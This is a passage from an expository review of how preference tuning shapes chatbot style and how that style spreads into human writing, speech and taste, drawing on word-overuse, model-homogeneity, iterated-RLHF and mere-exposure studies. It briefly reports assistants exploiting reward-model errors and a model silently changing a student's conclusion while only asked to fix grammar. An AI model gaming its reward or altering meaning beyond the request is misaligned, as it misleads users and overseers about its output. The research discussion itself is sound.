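Word choice is a purer test of taste because one word can replace another without changing an answer's content. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", that ChatGPT overused and that had suddenly become common in medical abstracts. They found no sign that the cause was the model's architecture, the choice of algorithms or the training text. Their evidence on whether RLHF was the cause was mixed. ChatGPT's abstracts were more predictable than human ones to Llama 2's chat version, which had been through RLHF, but slightly less predictable to the base version. An experiment with human raters was inconclusive, partly because people seemed to have become wary of "delve".

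Juzek and Ward (2025) tried again with a better design in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 to two versions of Llama 3.2, one before and one after preference tuning, and compared their continuations. The tuned version used "underscore" 125 times per million words, and the base version used it 4 times. For "nuanced" the figures were 51 and 0.6. The tuned version used 814 words significantly more than the base version did, and it used 813 of those significantly more than the human authors did.

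The two versions differ in other ways, such as training on example instructions, so Juzek and Ward also tested whether raters like these words. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire annotators in poorer countries. Participants chose between two abstracts of equal length on the same subject, one with many of the suspect words and one with few. After removing careless participants, the researchers had 4,039 choices, 52.4% of which favoured the abstract with more suspect words.

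That preference is tiny, about a tenth of a point in the Bradley–Terry formula, but training can magnify it. If RLHF used a penalty of 0.03 for straying from the starting model and ran until no further improvement was possible, a tenth of a point would multiply the odds of the favoured version by about 25. Real training is messier, but a preference too weak for any single rater to notice could plausibly give the model a very noticeable habit.

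However, participants chose the wordier abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word whose use had grown most, compared with 54.5% when it didn't. Juzek and Ward did not plan this comparison and say that it needs more data. Raters may never have liked "nuanced", and something else made Llama use it. Or they may have liked it once and grown tired of it, which would be taste drift.

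The main result is also harder to interpret because ChatGPT had been around for some time before the experiment. A simple account of preference tuning requires that raters preferred these words before assistants made them common, but the experiment can only show that raters slightly prefer them now.

### Similarity within and between models

If approval pushes every model towards the same favourites, assistants should come to write alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They scored the answers' similarity on a scale where 1 means practically the same. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to advertise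 a phone case, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

Jiang and colleagues compared these figures with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which is a weak comparison because such answers naturally have little in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead used pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so sharing a request does not explain all of the similarity. But neither group collected human answers, and nobody knows how similar 50 people's advertisements for the same phone case would be.

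Even the critics' own data show models giving similar answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. They also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more variety.

Approval is only one possible cause. Jiang and colleagues leave the question open and suggest that developers may share training data or train on text from other models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two lines of models through training. In one, the variety of outputs fell mostly during preference tuning and continued to fall during training on automatically checked answers. In the other, it collapsed before preference tuning, when the model learned to imitate example answers.

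Raters may also be partly to blame. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators favour text to which an untuned model already assigns high probability, even when choosing between equally correct answers. A reward model that predicted these annotators' choices perfectly would therefore still steer an assistant towards conventional prose, and collecting more of their choices wouldn't correct this.

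The equations of Wei and colleagues leave out rival assistants. Similarity between models, whatever its cause, makes this omission less of a problem. If the leading assistants all write in much the same way, someone who switches between them keeps reading roughly the same style.

### Expert and general readers

The choice of raters can reverse the result. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had trained writers and AI models write passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. The judges were 28 readers from leading American graduate writing programmes and 516 general readers with a college education. They saw unlabelled human and AI passages side by side and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style.

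The researchers tested the AI models with instructions and a few examples, and also tested ChatGPT after fine-tuning it on an author's complete works. The table gives the odds ratio for the AI passage, where a number above 1 means readers favoured it and a number below 1 means they favoured the human passage.

| Readers | Prompted AI: quality | Prompted AI: style | Fine-tuned AI: quality | Fine-tuned AI: style |
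|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing-programme readers | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.87 | 8.16 |
| General readers | 1.82 | 1.06 | 5.42 | 16.65 |

When the AI was only prompted, the trained readers strongly preferred human prose, while the general readers thought the AI wrote better. A developer who asked only the second group would have no reason to change the model's style. After fine-tuning, both groups favoured the AI. On quality, the trained readers chose the fine-tuned AI about 58% of the time and the general readers 70%, so the results were less lopsided than the odds ratios make them look.

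Fine-tuning removed much of what the trained readers disliked. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and clichés explained part of the trained readers' dislike of recognizable AI prose. Although none judged their own work, these readers had also written the human passages, so they may partly have been rewarding the style that writing programmes teach. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) examined the reasons judges gave in a version of the experiment with 131 general readers. Those readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and ease of reading, while the experts wrote about narrative voice, imagery and characters' inner lives.

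General readers also agreed little with one another about the quality of prompted passages. Their agreement was 0.08, against 0.41 for the trained readers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An average of such varied tastes may match the taste of few actual people. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgements of each example and found that reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well where people's preferences differed. A developer who replaced an expert panel with a general one could easily mistake the effect of changing raters for a drift in taste.

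### Drift when nobody's taste changes

A model's style can also drift while the raters and their tastes stay the same. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) studied what happens when a developer keeps retraining the reward model on the assistant's latest answers. Suppose the reward model scores a confident tone slightly too high. The assistant learns to sound more confident, and the next batch of comparisons consists largely of confident answers. Gauthier and colleagues show that retraining on raters' choices between these answers can reinforce the mistake rather than correct it, particularly when the reward model is too simple to represent what people want.

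They trace the problem to something that ordinary RLHF leaves out. Each answer earns a score now, but it also becomes training data and so changes the reward model's later scores. Their remedy adds a correction for this, which in its simplified form is proportional to

−(r − U) × s

where r is the answer's score, U is its true value to people, and s is how strongly training on the answer would change its own score. Overrated answers lose points, and they lose most where the reward model is easiest to sway. Because nobody knows U in practice, a second version estimates the error from successive reward models. If an answer's score falls after retraining, it was probably too high before.

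In a simulation with a fixed true value, ordinary RLHF approached the best answer and then moved away from it, while the corrected method reached it. Gauthier and colleagues then trained a small language model for 500 rounds, using a second, frozen model in place of human raters. An AI judge picked the winners on 817 test questions. The method that could consult the frozen model beat ordinary RLHF in 63% of the comparisons that had a winner, and the version that had to estimate the error won 55%. The frozen model's taste could not change, so taste drift played no part in these results. The comparison shows that the corrected methods did better, but not that ordinary RLHF got worse from round to round.

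Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, got a more reassuring result from a similar set-up, also with a fixed model as the rater. Over four rounds, the assistant exploited the reward model's errors less and less, though it never quite stopped. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all earlier rounds worked best. Gauthier and colleagues kept only the 50 latest examples in their simulation, which may explain some of the difference. But if tastes are changing, keeping old comparisons risks the reward lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe.

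OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real case of drift across model generations. It reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the increase to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76% of the datasets the company checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but two-thirds of its mentions of "goblin".

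The habit of mentioning goblins then spread to answers written without the Nerdy personality. Training on model-written examples can reinforce a habit like this, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's answers mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4's had, although the Nerdy personality was never available in GPT-5.5.

None of this required people to like goblins more. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI's employees kept reporting mentions of the creatures until someone found the cause. If users' and employees' tastes had changed along with the model, fewer of them would have noticed a problem.

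## How model style enters human writing and speech

A word that assistants overuse, such as "delve", can appear in a text because an assistant wrote the text, because an assistant polished a person's draft, or because a person who has picked up the assistant's habits wrote it unaided. All three kinds of text expose readers to the assistant's style, but only a change in people's unaided language shows that they have absorbed it. Large collections of text usually mix all three, so the best evidence of absorption comes from speech.

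### AI text on the web

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center estimated how much AI text people could encounter online. They ran 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web, taken between January 2021 and July 2026, through Open Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs that AI had written or heavily edited them. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was over a third.

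In the first half of 2026, the detector flagged 9% of .com pages but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. False alarms probably explain little of the .com figure, since the detector flagged only about 1% of .com pages in 2021. Pew Research Center notes that the snapshots probably underrepresent pages behind paywalls and logins. People also don't choose pages at random, so these figures are only a rough guide to exposure.

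Wording on the web has changed too. Em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words on pages published in the first half of 2023 to 11.2 on those published in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the frequency of a set of words that AI favours, including "delve" and "pivotal", rose from 12 to 26 per 10,000. But these averages combine human and AI pages. If AI wrote a third of the pages and human authors hadn't changed, a rate of about 22 em dashes per 10,000 words on the AI pages would produce the new average. That is one every 450 words, which is not a high rate for a chatbot.

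### What AI editing does to a text

Many people write their own draft and ask an assistant to improve it. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) tested how this affects the variety of people's writing. The paper covers more than 880,000 texts, but its rewriting experiment used only 2,000 of them, half Reddit stories and half research abstracts, all written before ChatGPT was released. Three models rewrote each text in response to neutral requests, such as to rephrase it or correct its grammar.

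The researchers gave every text a complexity score, which averages measures such as vocabulary variety and the distance between grammatically linked words. They then compared the variance of the scores, or how much the scores differed between texts, before and after rewriting. They report statistically significant falls in variance of 21–50%, although one significant fall in their main table works out to about 18%. The largest fall came when Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories. When the same model corrected the grammar of the abstracts, variance rose by 23%, but this result passed only one of their two statistical checks.

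Each text was compared with its own rewritten version, so the rewriting must have caused these differences. It also removed clues about the writers. A program that guessed the age group of members of the US Congress from their speeches scored 0.35 on the originals and 0.26 on the rewritten versions. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score 0.24.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, studied tone and meaning using 86 essays on self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021 and revised after expert feedback. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to three newer models. The models' revisions changed the meaning more than the students' did, and all in much the same direction, whereas the students' small changes went in various directions.

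The models also made the essays less personal. When asked for a general revision, they cut pronouns by 40–60% and increased adjectives by 57–90%, while the students typically changed each part of speech by less than 5%. When asked for minimal edits, the models still cut pronouns by 31–56%. Their revisions used more emotional language, both positive and negative. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. A model asked to fix the grammar changed the conclusion to say that America was not ready until it could introduce them efficiently.

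Sourati and colleagues, by contrast, found that rewriting preserved meaning. In their experiments, 87% of pairs of original and rewritten texts scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning. But a whole text's score can stay high even when one sentence of its conclusion changes, so the two findings may conflict less than they seem to.

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave an assistant to 55 of them, chosen at random. About half of the 55 used it lightly or not at all. The heavy users wrote essays that took no side 69% more often than people who had no assistant. They felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they reported similar satisfaction. Because participants chose how much to use the assistant, people with no strong views about money may have been the ones who let it write the essay,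 so this comparison can't show that heavy use made anyone neutral.

An assistant can change a person's published judgements in the same way. A detector classed 21% of the 75,000 peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference, as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues compared human and AI reviews of about 9,000 papers. The AI reviews gave slightly higher scores on average (4.43 against 4.13, which the paper's abstract wrongly calls a full point). They also commented less on clarity and much more on reproducibility. A conference could therefore apply different standards even if no reviewer's own standards had changed.

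### Trends in published writing

Sourati and colleagues also studied how variety in writing changed between 2018 and 2024, using 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 articles from the local news site Patch (to 2023 only) and 80,238 research abstracts. In all three collections, the variance of complexity declined after ChatGPT's release. In the abstracts it had already been falling, and it then fell nearly three times as fast. Average complexity scores rose over the same period, although Scimex's press summary, *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), describes the decline in variance as a fall in the complexity of language.

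The link to AI is less certain. Only the news articles showed a significant immediate drop when ChatGPT was released. Few local reporters can have been using ChatGPT within weeks of its release, so something else at Patch may explain part of that drop. The researchers then tested whether the share of AI text in earlier months helped predict later variance. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for the news articles. The Reddit result is fragile because the test used the previous 20 months, which meant estimating about 40 coefficients from some 60 usable months of data.

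Even a firm link would not show that people had absorbed the model's style. If more people ask ChatGPT to polish their stories each month, variance should fall, as it did in the rewriting experiment, even if the way they write unaided doesn't change.

It is also hard to tell from vocabulary whether people have picked up a model's style or used an assistant directly. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a paper on a rhetorical fad in language research, reviews several studies of vocabulary. Kobak and colleagues analysed more than 15 million abstracts from PubMed, a medical database, and found a sharp rise in hundreds of style words in 2023 and 2024. Mak and Walasek found changes in the wording, formality and tone of 4,820 student reports. When they had a GPT model rewrite reports from before ChatGPT, several of the same changes appeared, so direct use of an assistant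 could explain at least those.

In *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?*, Geng and Trotta (2024) point out that an abstract in ChatGPT's style may come from an author who used ChatGPT elsewhere and picked up its habits. This may well happen, but readers can't tell from the abstract alone whether it did.

### Words that ChatGPT favours in unscripted speech

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) searched podcasts for words that ChatGPT uses especially often, because people can't paste text into a spontaneous conversation. The July 2026 version covers 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of audio. To exclude scripted shows, they required at least two speakers who took turns, and trained a program to recognize the hesitations and corrections of unscripted talk.

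They found ChatGPT's favourite words by having GPT models polish older research abstracts and comparing the results with the originals. "Delve" came out on top. But people might have started to say "delve" more often anyway, so the researchers needed an estimate of how often they would have said it without ChatGPT. They used a method called synthetic control:

1. Count the share of episodes each month that contain "delve", starting six years before ChatGPT's release.
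2. Choose 100 "donor" words whose use followed a similar path in those six years. Leave out the words closest in meaning to "delve", since people may say them less if they switch to "delve". Also leave out words that ChatGPT strongly favours or avoids.
3. Find the weighted average of the donors that best matches the use of "delve" before the release. The main ingredients were "arc" (24%), "dose" (20%), "convey" (16%), "trauma" (12%) and "Mars" (11%).
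4. Calculate the same average for the months after the release. The gap between it and the actual use of "delve" is the estimated effect of ChatGPT.
5. Repeat the procedure for each donor word as if ChatGPT had affected that word instead. If many of them show similar gaps, the gap for "delve" means little.

The donor words seem an odd mix because only their past usage matters, not their meaning. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" departed from its forecast more sharply than any of the 100 donors did from theirs, after the researchers adjusted for how well each forecast had fitted before the release. The table gives the gap for "delve" in each type of podcast, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

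| Podcasts | 13–18 months after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| General sample | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |

The early rise is clear in science and technology, plausible in education and business, and too small to distinguish from chance in the general sample.

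Other words spread besides "delve". Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them by a statistically credible amount. The other eight became rarer, two by a statistically credible amount. The researchers repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release date and found almost no average change in the use of these words.

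The method works only if ChatGPT did not affect how often people use the donor words, which nobody can guarantee. The count may also include scripted speech. An episode counts if "delve" occurs in it even once, but the program that checked for unscripted speech analyzed only the middle of the recording. A host who had a real conversation after opening with an AI-written introduction could still have added to the count, since "delve" is a word one would expect in such an introduction.

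### Picking up words from a chatbot

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which participants spoke without a script. They published their plan in advance and analysed results from 496 people, who played a guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot described one of six pictures, and the participant had to guess which. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to use one word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random for each participant. After each of the 12 rounds, participants described the picture aloud. They used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17%.

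Participants then spent three minutes on arithmetic and pattern puzzles. Afterwards, with no chatbot present, they described new pictures and used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Finally, they chose which of the two words they preferred to use for each picture, and picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

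The words participants encountered were chosen at random, so the conversation must have caused the difference. Because the experiment took place in a single session, how long the difference lasts is unknown. Participants also gave the later descriptions for an imagined future player of the same game. Some of the effect may therefore reflect cooperation, such as sticking with "mug" because it had been the word throughout the game, rather than a lasting habit. The experiment makes it possible to trace a word to its source, but only over minutes, and the podcasts, which cover years, can't show where any one speaker got a word.

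People who never use an assistant may pick up its words from those who do. Yakura and colleagues simulated a network of 2,000 speakers who copy their neighbours, and added one source that always used the same word. The word also spread to speakers who had no direct contact with the source. Because the simulation assumes this copying, it shows how a style could reach raters who avoid AI, but not how often it does.

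### From words to ideas

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues extend the argument from words to beliefs. In their mathematical model, many users and one AI system try to estimate the same unknown quantity. The system combines its users' beliefs and reports the result to them. Each user treats this report as independent evidence, although it includes the user's own earlier opinion. Users therefore count their opinions twice, become more confident, and pass that confidence back to the system.

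The group fails to reach the truth if

number of users × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is the weight the system gives to each user's belief and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the system's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. The researchers accept that people may give less weight to a larger crowd, and that fact-checking pulls the other way. Their model also assumes that there is a truth to miss, which is not the case for a taste for short paragraphs.

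One study looked for signs of a feedback loop between AI models and their users in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with GPT models. After the release of new GPT versions, the variety of concepts in users' own messages dropped suddenly and stayed lower. In some cases variety increased instead, perhaps because people learned to use the models for more things.

Other changes could produce the same drops. A new version may attract different users, or make one kind of task, such as programming, so much easier that it crowds out others. People may paste more AI-written text into their messages. Users may also rephrase their requests less often if a better model interprets them correctly the first time. The drops were sudden, which fits these explanations, since changes in people's own ideas would probably build up gradually. These data are therefore at most weak evidence that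 assistants have narrowed what people think.

### When people recognize the style

A style can also become less common once people recognize it. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" and "intricate" became rarer in academic papers after March and April 2024, when researchers publicly identified them as signs of ChatGPT. More ordinary-looking words, such as "significant" and "additionally", kept spreading.

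Trends on the web are similarly mixed. Bestvater and colleagues found that AI-favoured words fell from 28 to 26 per 10,000 between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and that the "it's not just X, it's Y" construction became slightly rarer. But em dashes rose by 30% even though they are among the best-known signs of AI writing, so publicity alone does not seem to be enough to make a habit disappear.

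Newer models alone may explain the decline in written text. Yakura and colleagues found that when GPT-3.5 polished research abstracts, it multiplied the odds that an abstract contained "delve" by about 380. GPT-4o multiplied the odds by 40 and GPT-5 by 0.7, so polishing with GPT-5 would make the word rarer even if no author had learned to avoid it.

Speech gives better evidence of avoidance. In the general sample of podcasts, use of "delve" fell to 35% below the level expected without ChatGPT, which suggests that some people now avoid the word. If speakers had only encountered it less often, their use should have returned to the expected level. The evidence is not strong, because the confidence intervals for the other four types of podcast are all consistent with no change, and a forecast based on the years before ChatGPT becomes less reliable over time.

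Avoiding words associated with AI could limit the spread of a model's style, but mainly for features that people notice. In science and technology podcasts, "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" were still used more than expected after the use of "delve" had declined. Sentence rhythm or a habit of ending paragraphs neatly would be even harder to notice than these words.

### Using a word and approving of it

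The loop continues only if people come to approve of the style when they judge a model's answers, and speaking in that style does not show that they do. People pick up expressions even from colleagues who annoy them. A podcast host who says "delve" without thinking might still mark down an essay for using it. Avoiding a word does not show that a person dislikes reading it either, since they may drop "delve" only to avoid sounding like a chatbot.

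People can also approve of a style without imitating it. In the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, the heavy users felt that their essays were not in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as the other writers were with theirs. If they judged an assistant's answers the same way, they might reward a style they had never adopted.

The final choice between synonyms in Yakura and colleagues' experiment comes closest to measuring taste in these studies. A 63% preference corresponds to about half a point in the Bradley–Terry formula, roughly five times the preference for AI-favoured words that Juzek and Ward measured. But the participants were choosing words for their own use, a few minutes after a game had made one of the words familiar. No participants in these studies chose between two texts written by someone else, as raters do.

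## Whether repeated exposure makes people like something more

In 1968, the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed English speakers nonsense words, ideographs (written characters like those of Chinese) and photographs of men's faces, each between 0 and 25 times. According to Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect*, liking for all three rose with the number of showings, steeply at first and then more gently. Nothing varied except how often people saw each item, so Zajonc concluded that exposure alone was enough to increase liking, which is known as the mere exposure effect.

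Zajonc also found that, across 154 pairs of opposites, people usually rated the more common word more favourably. This is weaker evidence, since people may talk more about pleasant things.

Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis of 208 experiments found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. On the usual statistical assumptions, this means a person rating a familiar item would score it higher than a person rating an unfamiliar one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if exposure had no effect. The effect is moderate and doesn't always appear. Young (2022), in *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often*, reports that Jason Chow and colleagues failed to reproduce it with faces, one of the materials Zajonc used.

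### Why familiar things might feel better

The main explanation is processing fluency. Something people have encountered before is easier to take in, the ease feels mildly pleasant, and they attribute the pleasure to the thing itself. This would explain an odd result in Bornstein's analysis, that the effect is larger when people don't recognize what they have seen. Someone who remembers a picture knows why it is easy to take in, and has less reason to mistake the ease for liking.

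Fluency may not fully explain why repeated exposure increases liking. In *Subliminal Mere Exposure*, Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc (2000) flashed ideographs at 74 students for five thousandths of a second each, too briefly for anyone to make them out. Some students got 25 different ideographs, and others got five ideographs five times each. The second group then reported a better mood, choosing a more cheerful face on a five-point scale (2.75 against 2.26). In a further experiment, repetition also raised liking for shapes of a kind the students had not seen. Ease of processing can't easily explain that, so they concluded that repetition can also produce a general good feeling that carries over to whatever comes next.

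Other psychologists attribute the effect to salience, because things people have seen often also catch their attention more. How often an item appears compared with other items seems to matter more than the raw count. People who had seen an item nine times liked it more when the other items had appeared fewer than nine times than when they had appeared more than nine times. A style that most writers share would have this advantage as well as a high count, because readers would see it more often than other styles.

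### When liking peaks and falls

Liking typically rises with repeated exposure, peaks after 10 to 20 showings, and may then decline. Montoya and colleagues re-examined the research in 2017 and described this curve as an inverted U.

The timing of repeated exposure affects how much people come to like something. Cutting (2003), whose own experiments used paintings, notes that the effect is stronger when items appear in mixed order and some time passes before people rate them. Long, concentrated exposure tends to reduce liking. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, cite several measurements on a 100-point scale. Listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points between ten seconds and one minute in, and viewers' enjoyment of paintings fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. Students who had chosen a sticker for one of their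 belongings liked the sticker 4.5 points less three days later.

Repeated exposure probably increases liking more for complex things than for simple ones, since a simple thing has less left to notice. Six of the nine published studies that Bornstein reviewed on this point found this difference. For abstract paintings, though, one experiment found that people came to prefer the complex ones and another found the reverse.

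The effect of repeated exposure also depends on first impressions. In a 1972 experiment, repeated viewing made people like abstract paintings less if they had disliked them at first. In a study of 115 people, *Mere Exposure Makes Negative Pictures Less Likeable* (Pestonji-Dixon and Graf, 2018) found that unpleasant pictures seemed more repulsive after subliminal exposure. If prose works the same way, readers who find a style slightly annoying at first may find it more annoying the more they see it.

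The laboratory evidence suggests that reading one style for years could make someone like it more or less, depending on how they encounter it. Brief, scattered encounters that the reader doesn't notice should increase liking, but reading similar answers for eight hours a day while looking for faults might well reduce it.

### Cutting's Impressionists

Laboratory studies mostly use material that people have little reason to care about. James Cutting, a psychologist at Cornell University, asked whether exposure also shapes taste in art, and in particular whether it helps famous paintings stay famous.

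James Cutting chose 66 pairs of Impressionist pictures, matching each pair by painter, general style, similar subject and approximate date. He and an assistant searched Cornell's libraries and found 4,232 reproductions of the pictures in 980 books. When 166 undergraduates chose between the pictures in each pair, they preferred the one that appeared in more books 59% of the time. They said they recognized fewer than 3% of the pictures, so they can't usually have been choosing pictures they already knew they liked.

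A smaller group of academics and graduate students chose the more widely reproduced picture 57% of the time. Children aged six to nine chose it 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. Cutting took this as support for mere exposure, because children have had little time to see Impressionist art. But the children may also have judged the pictures by different standards, as they seemed to like bright colours.

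These results have the same weakness as Zajonc's word pairs. Publishers may reproduce some pictures more often because they are better, and students may prefer them for the same reason. Cutting therefore changed the exposure himself. He began each of 21 lectures in a perception course by showing about a dozen pictures, for about two seconds each and without comment. Over the term, students could see the less reproduced picture of each pair four times and the more reproduced one once. At the next class, 116 students chose between the pictures in each pair.

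The class that had seen the pictures in lectures picked the more reproduced one 48% of the time. An earlier class that had not seen them in lectures picked it 57% of the time for the same 51 pairs. Preference changed in 50 of the pairs, and in 41 of those it moved away from the more reproduced picture. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the shift is about 0.36 points after three extra two-second viewings.

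The comparison class had taken the course two years earlier, so students were not randomly assigned to see the pictures. Still, one year's students seem unlikely to have been unusually fond of the less reproduced picture in so many pairs. The experiment is good evidence that a little exposure can shift people's preferences between two similar, high-quality paintings. The exposure removed the old preference without clearly creating a new one, and the experiment didn't test poor paintings.

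Cutting's conclusion comes close to describing a loop in which museums and publishers show the public certain pictures, the public comes to like them, and its interest rewards the museums and publishers for showing them again. He thought this helped keep a set of famous works stable for a century or more, and he did not regard it as sinister.

### Millais and Kinkade

Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013), in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, suspected that Cutting's result depended on his using only good paintings. If exposure helps people see what is in a picture, it should raise their opinion of good work and lower their opinion of bad work.

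Researchers at the University of Leeds tested whether repeated exposure makes people like paintings more. They used 60 landscapes, 48 by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages whom critics often mock, and 12 by the respected Victorian painter John Everett Millais. More than 100 students took part, according to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*. *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013) puts the exposed group at 57 students. That group saw some paintings once and others four or five times over seven weeks of classes, while a control group saw the paintings only when rating them. Both groups rated how much they liked each painting on a 10-point scale.

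| Painter | Control group | Exposed group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinkade | 5.80 | 4.92 | −0.88 |
| Millais | 5.22 | 5.67 | +0.45 (not significant) |

These averages come from *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment*, a philosophical paper that sharply criticizes the experiment. The main finding is the drop in Kinkade's average. Meskin and colleagues compare his paintings to a badly made beer, whose faults become obvious only after a few sips.

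The averages fit this explanation, but the rest of the data fit it less well. Exposure did not have significantly different effects on ratings of the two painters, which was the crucial test. Within the exposed group, students rated the Kinkades they had seen several times lower than those they had seen once. The same was true of the Millais paintings, though that gap could have been due to chance. This pattern looks more like students getting tired of the paintings in general than getting better at judging quality.

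Before exposure, students liked the Kinkades better than the Millais paintings. The researchers and the critics were the ones who judged Kinkade the bad painter. Hyperallergic's *Bad Art Definitely Bad, Science Confirms* (2013) notes that more participants had heard of Millais than of Kinkade.

The mix of paintings is also a problem because four out of five were Kinkades. Students may have grown tired of cottages at dusk without learning anything about the paintings' faults. That would still be a change of taste, and it might be better evidence of how people respond to a style that turns up everywhere than the intended experiment would have been.

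The idea is hard to test fairly because researchers' own reactions can affect which paintings they choose. Meskin, Moore and colleagues' *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* describes a later search for more bad art, in which the researchers considered the painter Armen Eloyan. They dropped him after his pictures grew on them, reasoning that truly bad pictures should have become less likeable. Selecting paintings this way makes a study more likely to find that people don't warm to bad art.

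Cutting replied in *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism* that one bad painter cannot represent all bad art. He said a proper test would need at least two bad painters with matching results and at least two good ones, all from the same period. He accepted that exposure might work differently for good and bad art, and he had never denied that quality matters. He claimed that people will prefer the picture they have seen more often if all else is equal, though he admitted that all else may rarely be equal.

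The two experiments conflict less than the headlines suggested. Cutting's students chose between closely matched pictures and tended to prefer the ones they had been shown more often. The Leeds students rated pictures one at a time, and exposure did not reliably raise their ratings of either painter. Neither result settles whether aesthetic value is real. For taste drift, the Leeds result is mainly a reason not to assume that familiarity always increases liking.

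### From single items to a style

Users seldom read the same answer from an assistant twice, but they do see the same style repeatedly. For this exposure to change their tastes, liking has to carry over from texts they have read to new texts in the same style. The philosopher Bence Nanay made the equivalent point about Cutting's work. Seeing one Monet repeatedly may make you fonder of that painting without making you fonder of Impressionism.

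Cutting agreed that his experiments concerned particular paintings, and said that nearly all research on mere exposure shows people the same item repeatedly. He described a better test, in which people would see many landscapes by Alfred Sisley and then rate Sisley landscapes they had not seen before, perhaps against some by Camille Pissarro.

Liking may carry over to new answers that share a familiar layout. If exposure increases liking through fluency, the ease of processing something, then a reader who has seen hundreds of answers with the same layout should find the next one easier to take in, and so like it more, whatever its subject. Part of that ease would come from having learned where to look rather than from a change in taste.

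The clearest evidence comes from the second experiment by Monahan and colleagues, in which 205 students saw flashes of either ideographs or random polygons. Each student then rated 15 items on a five-point scale: five they had seen, five new ones of the same kind, and five of the other kind. The average ratings were 3.03 for the items they had seen, 2.94 for new ones of the same kind, and 2.56 for the other kind. New items of the same kind therefore had about four-fifths of the advantage that seen items had over the other kind.

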